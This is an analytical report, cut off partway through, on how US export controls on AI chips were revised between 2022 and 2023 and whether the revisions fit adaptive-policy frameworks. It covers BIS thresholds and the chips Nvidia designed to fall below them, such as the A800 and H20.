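# US AI chip export rules, 2022 to 2025: how they were revised, and whether the revisions amounted to adaptive policy

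## What makes a policy adaptive, and how US chip export rules are changed

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules on which advanced processors companies may sell abroad, to which buyers, and when they need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers such controls, issued its first broad set for AI chips on October 7, 2022. Between then and December 2025, the government changed the rules repeatedly, mostly with China in mind. The chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning the same product can serve a commercial data centre or a weapons laboratory. The Government Accountability Office (2025), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the export control system as a way to manage the security risks of such sales while facilitating legitimate trade.

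A rule with so many versions may have been designed to adapt, or officials may have kept having to patch it. A reader can tell which by looking up what officials had committed themselves to before each change. The number of revisions doesn't settle the question, because either approach would produce a similar series of amendments.

### Signposts, triggers and actions chosen in advance

The vocabulary for describing such commitments comes from long-range planning, much of it from the RAND Corporation's work for the US Army after the Cold War. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) noted that every plan rests on assumptions about the future, that organisations seldom write these down, and that some may fail while the plan is still running. For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, the planner defines a signpost, "an event or threshold that clearly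 indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Dewar gives an everyday example in a later book of the same title. A plan to dine on a restaurant's patio assumes good weather. A morning forecast of rain is the signpost, and the diner who sees it moves the table indoors or picks another day.

The 1993 team thought the hard part was finding unambiguous signposts that nobody can fake. They were writing about army doctrine, but the warning also applies to the chip market, where some buyers have strong reasons to hide what they bought.

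RAND's European branch took the idea into civilian policy with a 1997 study written for the Dutch government, *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking*. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set out the general approach in 2001. In Walker's restatement, *Adapt or Perish* (2015), planners assemble a basic plan, write down the conditions it needs to succeed, work out how it could fail, set up monitoring, and prepare their responses before the plan starts. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) calls the critical value of a signpost a trigger. Once the signpost passes that value, the plan calls for an action it already specifies. That action may defend the plan without altering it, correct it, exploit an opportunity, or reopen the whole plan because its basic assumptions no longer hold.

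Dewar's team included the threshold in the signpost. Later work separated the two, and the distinction is worth keeping because a government can watch something closely for years without saying what reading would make it act.

A flood defence shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a coastal authority has a dike that meets its safety standard until the sea rises 50 centimetres above today's level. Haasnoot and colleagues would call this the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which the present measure stops meeting its objective. Raising the dike takes ten years, and the authority's engineers think the sea could rise by as much as 10 millimetres a year, or 10 centimetres during construction, so the trigger has to be set at 40 centimetres. The signpost is the sea level at a particular gauge, averaged over several years so that one stormy winter does not start construction. The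 action is to raise the dike by a metre, using drawings the authority keeps on file, and one office is responsible for reading the gauge. If the authority instead waited for a flood before raising the dike, it might end up with an identical dike, but it would have made an ad hoc revision, a change in response to an event with no criterion or response declared beforehand.

Choosing what to measure is harder than the example suggests. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) divides the value of a signpost into relevance (how well the quantity tracks what the planner worries about) and observability (how well the data reveal the quantity). Quantities that are more relevant tend to be harder to observe. A flood planner worries about the flood that comes once in a hundred years, but such floods are too rare for the record to show a change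 in time to act, so the planner may instead track the upper range of yearly peak flows over three decades. This trade-off is sharper for chip controls. The US government would most like to know how much American hardware adds to China's military and AI capabilities, but it can observe that only poorly. It can easily observe a chip's specifications, but these are several causal steps removed from the harm.

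Calling a chip rule adaptive describes how its makers designed it and does not imply that it works well. A rule with a badly chosen trigger could do worse than an alert official with no plan at all. Dewar and colleagues conceded that a planning method cannot be proved effective in the short run, and that even years of watching a single plan prove little unless a rival plan runs alongside it.

### Planned adaptation, and how seldom agencies practise it

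Numerical triggers suit dikes, but regulators rarely use them, and a fair test of export controls needs a standard that some real agency has met. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) provide one in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. They reserve the term "planned adaptation" for cases that combine a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy afresh with a systematic effort to gather new factual information for that re-evaluation. Their definition doesn't require a trigger value. They contrast planned adaptation with rules that change because "reality bites back", when events force a revision after a rule fails to prevent a visible calamity or its opponents erode its legitimacy.

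The researchers collected 32 US federal initiatives that reportedly involved planned revision of rules. More than half failed the first check, which was whether the initiative had actually happened and had affected the substance of any rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other cases were excluded because the agency changed its rules without trying to learn how they had worked ("changing without learning"), or studied its rules but did not change them. The highway safety agency, for example, had produced a series of reports on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used one to adjust a rule.

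Five cases remained: national air quality standards, aircraft safety certification, the monitoring of drugs already on the market, and two sets of nutrition requirements, one for people and one for animals. The air quality programme is the fullest example. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the current evidence on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and only then do policy officials consider a new standard. For airborne particles, Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The standard moved from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and later to particles of 2.5 micrometres, as studies linked smaller particles to illness. However, the EPA missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

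McCray and colleagues found their cases by asking around, so five out of 32 is not a measured rate. Of the 32 cases, 28 belonged to agencies with environmental, health or safety duties, and none concerned export controls. The survey still shows that an American regulator can do this, and it gives good reason to distrust a bare promise of periodic review.

Lawyers who study natural resources reached a similar view. Since the 1970s ecologists have urged agencies to practise adaptive management, in which managers set goals, model the system, act, monitor the result and adjust. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, found that federal agencies had adopted the name but weakened the content. They call the result "a/m-lite" and judge it closer to ad hoc contingency planning than to planned learning. One of their examples is the Forest Service's 2008 planning rule. Its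 preamble praises adaptive management more than twenty times, but the binding text uses the term only twice, once to define it and once to call it the essence of land planning, and never explains how to carry it out. A wetlands rule from the same year required permit applicants to write an adaptive management plan but left the local district engineer to work out the appropriate measures when the need arose. Statements about chip controls need the same check of whether their language about updating appears in the binding rules.

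### The instruments BIS can use

BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which include a control list whose numbered entries describe goods by their technical characteristics. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data. An exporter whose chip fits the entry needs a licence for the destinations to which the control applies. Officials judge the application under a licence review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. Moving a country from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can reopen a market without changing any technical threshold. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. These rules are especially important for AI chips because most leading ones are made in Taiwan.

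BIS changes all of these by amending the regulations, and it has unusual freedom to do so. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and be ready to defend the final version in court. The U.S. Code's section on *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from the general requirements for rulemaking and judicial review, with exceptions that concern penalties. BIS may still ask for comments, and for chips it has done so through interim final rules, which take legal effect before the agency considers the comments. The October 2022 controls were issued this way, as was BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later.

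Congress has no vote on an amendment. The President must notify one committee in each chamber beforehand and explain the amendment's intent and rationale, but the statutory section gives those committees no power to object. Other departments review drafts, and their disagreements probably delay a rule more than any statutory waiting period does.

This freedom makes it easy for BIS to revise its rules, but the law does little to make it learn. Ruhl and Fischman argue that administrative law fits adaptive management badly because courts are used to reviewing one final decision and struggle with an agency that keeps adjusting its policy. BIS's exemption largely spares it that problem. It also frees BIS from a duty, in place since 1946 and listed among McCray and colleagues' 32 initiatives, to give reasons when it refuses a petition to amend a rule.

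Sometimes BIS skips the published rule and sends a single company an is-informed letter, which says that exports of a certain product or to a certain buyer now need a licence. The requirement binds the company on receipt, and competitors and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it. In April 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would limit such letters to 60 days unless BIS converted them into something more formal, according to Congress.wiki's summary of the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026).

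The Entity List applies to organisations rather than products. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, votes on each proposal within 30 days of its circulation unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a simple majority but removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so the process favours tightening whatever the evidence on a given company. A department that loses the vote can appeal through two higher bodies and finally to the President.

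| Instrument | What it changes | How fast | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the regulations, often an interim final rule | Control-list entries, licence review policies, foreign direct product rules | No compulsory comment period; can bind on publication | BIS, after review by other departments; two committees of Congress receive notice |
| Is-informed letter | One company's licence requirements | On receipt | The executive branch alone; no publication |
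| Addition to the Entity List | Licence requirements for a listed organisation | Vote within 30 days, then publication | Majority of the committee |
| Removal from the Entity List, or change to an entry | The same | Vote within 30 days, then publication | Every member of the committee |

Among these instruments, only the Entity List has a regular review written into its own procedures. The committee must check whether the grounds for each listing still apply and research whether names, addresses and affiliates are correct, and BIS gives the interval as a year. On paper, this is close to planned adaptation because it combines a commitment to reconsider with a duty to collect facts. But the committee may learn little from these reviews, given what McCray and colleagues found when they looked for promised reviews. The same procedures let any member department propose a change at any time, for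 any reason it can persuade the others to accept.

### Five questions to put to each revision

The planning literature and the American survey together provide a test that readers can apply to every change in the chip rules using the public record.

1. Was a signpost declared? Officials must have named, before the change, a quantity or fact that they would track.
2. Was a trigger value set? They must have said what reading would call for action.
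3. Was the response specified? The rule, or a statement that came with it, must have described what BIS would then do.
4. Was someone charged with monitoring? An office or committee must have had the job of collecting the information and reporting it.
5. Did the change follow the observation within a reasonable time?

Raso and colleagues offer a standard for judging what is "reasonable": neither detection nor response should be slower than the change itself. If a chipmaker can redesign a product to fit under a threshold within months, a correction that takes two years has failed, even if every official did the job properly.

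Some of the questions carry more weight than others. An agency that improvises well can pass the fifth, and with a competent intelligence staff it can also pass the fourth, so a quick response is weak evidence of adaptive design. The second and third are the most demanding. The EPA's air quality programme, the best American example available, would fail both, because Congress set a date for each review but did not specify what evidence would change the standard or by how much. A chip rule that failed both could still count as planned adaptation if BIS had committed itself to a review and gathered fresh evidence for it. Without those two things, it would be an ad hoc revision, however sensible its content.

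BIS routinely collects information through licensing, and some of it could be used for monitoring. A law of August 2025 requires it to report each year to two committees of Congress on certain licence applications, naming the applicant, the recipient, the item, the value and the decision. Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade publication, notes that the reports cover only recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a companion list of military end users. The first report fell due in August 2026, after the period this report covers. The figures could serve as a signpost only if someone specified what they are evidence of and what level would matter.

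The test can also mistake a planned policy for an improvised one, because it relies on the public record. Officials may have agreed on triggers in private and kept them secret, perhaps because publishing them would show chip designers and smugglers how much they can get away with. This possibility deserves only limited weight, because an undisclosed plan gives exporters no guidance and outsiders cannot check it.

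### What the rival explanations predict

If a revision fails the test, something other than a declared plan produced it. Three possible causes recur in accounts of the chip rules, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

If a company that stands to lose sales lobbies successfully, the revised rule should resemble what it asked for, perhaps down to an exemption that fits one product. The revision should come soon after the company gains access to the officials who decide, even if no new facts about chips or China have emerged. Lobbying can also lead to stricter rules, because rival firms and advocates of tighter controls lobby too.

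If changes of leadership drive the revisions, the revisions should cluster after a new president or new senior officials take office, and should move in the direction of views those people already held. They may also remove a predecessor's entire rule instead of adjusting its numbers. The technical facts can be the same before and after the handover. A new administration took office in January 2025, which makes this prediction easy to examine but also easy to over-apply, since anything that happened afterwards will seem to fit.

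If the revisions were reactions to events, each would come soon after something conspicuous, such as a new Chinese chip, a smuggling case or a product just below a threshold, and would address little beyond that episode. Equally important developments that attracted no attention would bring no change. This explanation is the closest to adaptive policy, and vague signposts make the two hard to tell apart. If officials have announced only that they will monitor technology and evasion, nearly any event will fit. A stated trigger value removes the ambiguity, which is another reason to give the second question so much weight.

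Cases are most informative when the explanations imply different outcomes. If a signpost passes its trigger in a month with no headlines, new officials or company lobbying, and BIS then does what it had said it would do, adaptive design is the only explanation that fits. If the trigger is passed but BIS does nothing until an election or a chief executive's visit, the design existed only on paper and something else moved the policy.

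More often the causes will be mixed. An event may put a question on the agenda, lobbying may shape the answer, and new officials may be willing to sign it. Pressure can also start a planned process, as it did when lawsuits forced the EPA to begin reviews that the law already required. The causes are harder to separate when the instrument is private. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, faced questions about an is-informed letter that concerned AI models, not chips. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models' guardrails with the White House before the letter went out. According to S&P Global, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report and said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Both accounts could be true, and without a criterion on record from before the letter, an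 outsider has no good way to tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

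## October 2022: the first thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

The US government first set thresholds for AI chips in a private letter to Nvidia, six weeks before BIS published a rule. Nvidia designs most of the processors on which companies train AI models. On August 26, 2022, the government imposed an immediate licence requirement on sales to China and Russia of Nvidia's established data-centre processor, the A100, and its forthcoming successor, the H100, according to a company disclosure quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds for both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, as Showers (2022) reported in *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China*. Nvidia called these thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", according to Converge Digest.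 Its rival AMD could no longer sell the MI250 in China but thought it could still ship the older MI100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

The letter showed Nvidia the test that BIS would later apply to everyone. Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the quarter included about $400 million of sales to China that the requirement might affect, and that how much it lost would depend partly on whether customers wanted its "alternative product offerings". The phrase may have meant older chips already in the catalogue, but officials had public notice before they issued the rule that Nvidia intended to keep selling chips to the same customers.

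### A lead with no target size

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the policy's aim on September 16, between the letters and the rule. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but for advanced logic and memory chips he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who ran export administration at BIS, told a public briefing on October 13 that the new rule served this aim (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022).

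The old aim was loose, but officials could have based a trigger on it. Suppose the target were a two-generation lead, and the signpost were the newest generation of American chips on sale. Each launch would be a trigger for BIS to allow exports of the generation that had just fallen two behind. If Chinese factories came within one generation, the lead would be below target, and BIS would tighten the supply of chipmaking tools. Someone would first have to define a generation, but officials could then measure whether the gap was above or below two.

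If the aim is a lead "as large as possible", a wider lead is always better, so no measurement of the gap can justify loosening the rules and every measurement leaves room to tighten them. Any trigger for revising the rules has to come from the limits on what is possible, such as the supply of foreign substitutes. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, raised that limit on October 27 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he says that stopping an American firm from shipping something ubiquitous elsewhere achieves nothing. BIS could have turned this into a trigger by promising to release a chip once foreign firms were selling China a stated volume of an equivalent. Kendler promised only that reviewers would consider foreign availability when they judged licence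 applications.

An official might reply that this aim needs no trigger, because if the threshold stays fixed while American chips improve, the lead grows without any revision. Estevez seems to have thought this way. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked him whether the chip threshold would rise as technology advanced or stay fixed, Estevez called it a floor and said he expected to stick to it. That position is coherent, but it works only if the threshold measures what matters and chipmakers cannot easily design around it.

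### Two conditions that a chip had to meet together

BIS issued the rule on October 7, and its chip controls took effect two weeks later. The new entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it both could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic to and from its working memory, and scored 4,800 or more on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

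Bit length is the size of the numbers a chip operates on. A typical AI chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a similar score at either precision. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but BIS counted only the speed without skipping.

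Nvidia lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore met both conditions, so exporting it to China required a licence that BIS would deny by default. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but slower links.

| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
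|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance (trillion operations per second × bit length) | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Covered by 3A090? | Only if both conditions hold | Yes | No |

The A100 exceeded the processing threshold by 4 percent and matched the link threshold exactly. Officials probably started from the A100's specifications, as the August letter also suggests. The entry covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could have avoided it by lowering either figure. Cutting the A100's computing power by about 4 percent would have been enough. The H100 had more than three times the processing power that the threshold required, so slowing its links was the practical option.

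BIS applied the control to every buyer in China, civilian or military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this choice to an earlier failure. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres kept obtaining them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Officials had learned from that episode, though no earlier commitment had required them to act on what they learned.

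### Supercomputers, factories and people

A second control covered less powerful chips, but only if the exporter knew that they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. This control applied to the A800. At Nvidia's published 64-bit rate of 19.5 trillion calculations per second, about 5,100 A800s would reach the limit if they fitted into that space. But BIS expected the control to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the new chip and computer entries.

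The rest of the rule concerned China's ability to make such chips itself. CSIS argues that this part was essential. A ban on sales alone would have handed Nvidia's Chinese revenue to local designers, who lacked the customers to catch up. BIS therefore required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that an exporter knew would help produce chips at an advanced Chinese plant. A plant counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

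- logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, or at a production node of 16 or 14 nanometres or less;
- DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more.

Applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while plants owned by American or allied companies got case-by-case review. The threshold for logic chips was set at a level China had only just reached. According to CSIS, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel, and the United States was now trying to shut that production down. The controls therefore aimed to set China back as well as keep the United States ahead.

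From October 12, BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing equipment for those advanced plants, even if the equipment was outside US jurisdiction. Chipmaking tools often need their makers' engineers on site, so losing American staff could hurt a factory that already owned its machines. Estevez conceded that the provision had surprised many people, and said he wanted it to cover decision-makers and those working on the production lines, not "the billing clerk".

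### How soon the A800 and H800 appeared

Nvidia confirmed the A800 to Reuters on November 7, one month after BIS issued the rule and 17 days after the chip controls took effect. Reporters had already found the chip in Chinese server sellers' advertisements. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the chip went into production in the third quarter. Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ended in October, so production had begun by about the time the chip controls took effect, and perhaps before BIS issued the rule, which the August letter makes plausible.

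The spokesperson added that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the government's test. This mattered because 3A090 also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster link, so the A800 would still have been covered if customers could remove a software limit.

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reports that sales of alternative products in China largely offset the revenue lost to the restrictions that quarter. It does not name the products, and older chips may account for some of the sales. The H800, the corresponding version of the H100, followed in March 2023, five months after the rule. Fortune (2023) describes the A800 and H800 as slightly modified flagship chips, relabelled for the Chinese market.

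Whether this counts as evasion depends on what BIS intended. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment. Officials may have regarded a slower chip as an acceptable result, since Kendler had stressed that BIS had drawn the controls narrowly. By October 2023 they no longer did, and a senior official described the revised rule as an effort to close loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily.

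### What officials said about later changes

BIS invited comments on the October rule until December 12, 2022, but kept the docket open until February 1, 2023. The docket lists 49 comments. In the preamble, BIS asked whether the chips needed a broader or different scope of control. This was a real opening for criticism, but it did not commit BIS to measuring what the rule achieved.

Kendler told the October briefing that BIS regularly reviews its controls and China's attempts to obtain advanced technology, and revises the controls "as needed". Exporters could not tell from this what findings would prompt a revision. A signpost would have been more specific. For instance, BIS could have tracked how long a cluster of the best exportable chips takes to train a reference model compared with a cluster of H100s, and lowered the threshold if the exportable cluster took less than, say, one and a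 half times as long. The A800 would have been the first chip to test.

Estevez came closer to naming a condition when he said that his wider review of controls on China would be done "when the Chinese change their behavior". Brendan Bordelon of Politico then asked what China would have to do for the controls to stop and later be rolled back. Estevez mentioned threats to neighbours, human rights violations, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion, and added that changing China's behaviour was not his job. He did not say which controls BIS would lift if China met some of these demands, which made his answer hard for anyone to plan around.

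He was more definite about evasion, saying that he expected attempts to get round the rule and that BIS would look for ways to stop them. He said this work would involve analysts with high security clearances, intelligence agencies to which he could assign questions, and a weekly staff meeting about what to control next. BIS therefore had a monitoring staff in October 2022, but it had not said publicly what they should measure or what findings would lead to a change in the rule.

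Two provisions in the rule paired a condition with a response. One was a temporary general licence that let companies from outside China and other countries of concern keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. It ran until April 7, 2023. BIS asked firms how much they relied on it, what they had done to reduce their dependence on China, and why it should consider an extension. This came close to planned adaptation, but it addressed only the side effects on supply chains, not whether the chip thresholds worked.

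Under the other provision, if a multilateral export control regime adopted controls on the same technology, BIS would replace its own controls with the regime's. Kendler said BIS planned to propose its new parameters for chipmaking equipment to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. Wassenaar's 42 member countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so adoption was very unlikely months after the invasion of Ukraine. The condition was also a poor measure of success, because a regime could adopt identical thresholds however badly they performed.

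### Two assumptions behind the rule

Dewar's method is to identify the assumptions a plan cannot do without. The chip thresholds depended on the assumption that link speed separates chips for training AI from other powerful chips. This assumption had a good engineering basis. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle when the links are slow. A chip in a games console, by contrast, mostly works alone. CSIS explains that the White House chose the link-speed condition to cover chips designed for networking in data centres while leaving console chips on sale.

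Link speed was easy to observe, but it was a reliable sign of a training chip only while designers had no reason to change it on its own, and the rule gave them a reason. At least two major Chinese server makers were soon offering the A800, one of them in a product it had previously promoted with the A100. The link-speed condition had failed as a way to recognise training chips by November 7, 2022, at the latest.

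A weaker version of the assumption could still have been true. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100, but that its slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre that joins thousands of chips. If the downgrade had delayed Chinese developers and raised their expenses enough, the control would still have achieved much of its purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have measured this effect, but it had not committed to doing so. BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, citing public comments, technological developments and its own analysis of the rule's effect on national security.

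The controls on chipmaking tools depended on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies also make equipment that advanced factories need. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* warned that, without similar controls abroad, foreign firms would have a strong commercial incentive to fill the gap. Estevez thought he had time because, he said, only American companies made the 11 or so tools that BIS had added to its list, and ASML of the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron of Japan would need a while to develop substitutes. He expected an agreement "in the near term" and offered to exempt countries that imposed similar controls from the foreign direct product rule. He also had a timeline in mind but declined to give it. The deadline may have been a real trigger for action, but because it was private, outsiders could not tell when it passed or what BIS would do then.

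Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March, and they took effect on July 23. Dutch controls on advanced lithography and some other machines took effect on September 1, almost eleven months after the American rule. Kendler later said that BIS "could not wait" for allies in 2022 and that some had since adopted similar controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023). In November 2023 she was still seeking international controls on the chips themselves, and relied on the foreign direct product rule in the meantime. BIS had promised to replace its own controls with multilateral ones, but the promise did not apply because Japan and the Netherlands had acted through national measures outside Wassenaar.

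## October 2023: new thresholds and the promise of yearly updates

BIS replaced its first chip thresholds on October 17, 2023, eleven months after Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800 for China. BIS wrote in the new rule's preamble that it had kept studying the 2022 controls and had learned some chips outside them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The day before, an official had told reporters that the revision would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

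### Why density replaced link speed

Nvidia had kept the A800 outside the 2022 entry by slowing the links between chips, so BIS removed the link-speed condition. The A800's processing score of 4,992 exceeded the threshold of 4,800, so it now needed a licence based on its computing power alone. In one reply to public comments, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", although the new entry has no link-speed condition. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, which would mean officials decided to drop the condition fairly late.

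A buyer could still try to assemble the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks officials probably wanted to lower the processing threshold to 1,600 for this reason. On its own, that threshold would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which officials did not want to control. BIS therefore paired it with a second measure, performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing power per square millimetre of silicon. Newer designs and factories fit more operations into the same area, so density is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is.

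The rule defines the two measures as follows:

- total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
- performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually calculate the score by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length, as under the 2022 rule. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

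The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that are made with non-planar transistors. According to CSET, Kendler clarified on November 6 that caches on a logic die count towards the area but separate stacks of memory do not.

The density threshold lets the new rule cover a large chip that has been split into smaller ones. Suppose a chip scores 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimetres, a density of 4,800 ÷ 811 = 5.92. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would score only 1,600 but occupy about 270 square millimetres, so its density would still be 5.92. The rule requires a licence for a data-centre chip that reaches both 1,600 and 5.92, so it would cover all three. BIS may have chosen the two numbers by similar reasoning.

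### Licence, notification or neither

BIS divided the entry into two paragraphs. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers slightly less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Each paragraph has two tests, and a chip that meets either one is covered.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
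|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |

Before applying these numbers, an exporter has to determine whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". If it is not, the entry does not cover it below a TPP of 4,800, and above that score a sale to China needs only a notification. Kendler warned in her November briefing, which the trade newsletter WTTL published in edited form, that a chip's technical characteristics could make it a data-centre product even if its maker did not market it as one.

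For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 10 percent above the 4,800 threshold, so exporters had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D, which scored 4,707 and needed no notification, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*.

The notification procedure, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, gives BIS and other departments 25 days to review a planned export. If they object, the exporter must apply for a licence. Sales to military users do not qualify for the exception. BIS wrote that the notice would also let officials evaluate the security risk of chips in this range. In effect, anyone who designed a chip to sit just under the licence threshold would have to tell the government about it. CSET pointed out that BIS had not disclosed the standard it would use to judge these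 notices.

BIS also expanded the controls from China and Macau to a total of 44 countries plus Macau, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Officials would presume denial of licence applications for countries under a US arms embargo, and generally presume approval for the others. BIS wanted to see where the chips went because it had reports of Chinese firms buying them through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

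To deal with the subsidiaries, BIS required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an embargoed country. In CSET's example, the sale of an H100 to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably get a licence, but a sale to Alibaba's subsidiary there would not. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider based elsewhere, and BIS asked the public how it might regulate that.

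### How the H20 fits under the thresholds

*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the BIS press release, presented the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". By November 9, 23 days after the release, Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, the most important of which was the H20, and expected to mass-produce them within a month. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported the specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* and admitted that they had thought the rule closed every loophole they could imagine.

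The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Both figures give the same score:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia built it on the H100's die, the GH100. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a specification listing for another chip of the same generation, puts the die area at 814 square millimetres, so:

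performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

This density agrees with the 2.9 in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The H20 is at only about half of 3A090.a's thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density. It comes much closer to meeting the notification paragraph's two tests. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below the 2,400 at which the first test begins, and its density is 9 percent below the 3.2 that the second requires. Nvidia could therefore sell the chip to China without a licence and without notifying BIS.

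The H20's large die helped keep it below the density threshold. The chip has 41 percent fewer cores than the fullest version of the H100, but the formula counts the whole die, including unused silicon. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the chip would have reached a density of 3.2 and required a notification. The density test thus made Nvidia use expensive silicon for a slower product, which raised the product's cost but did not keep it off the market.

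The other two chips, the L20 and the L2, fit under different parts of the line.

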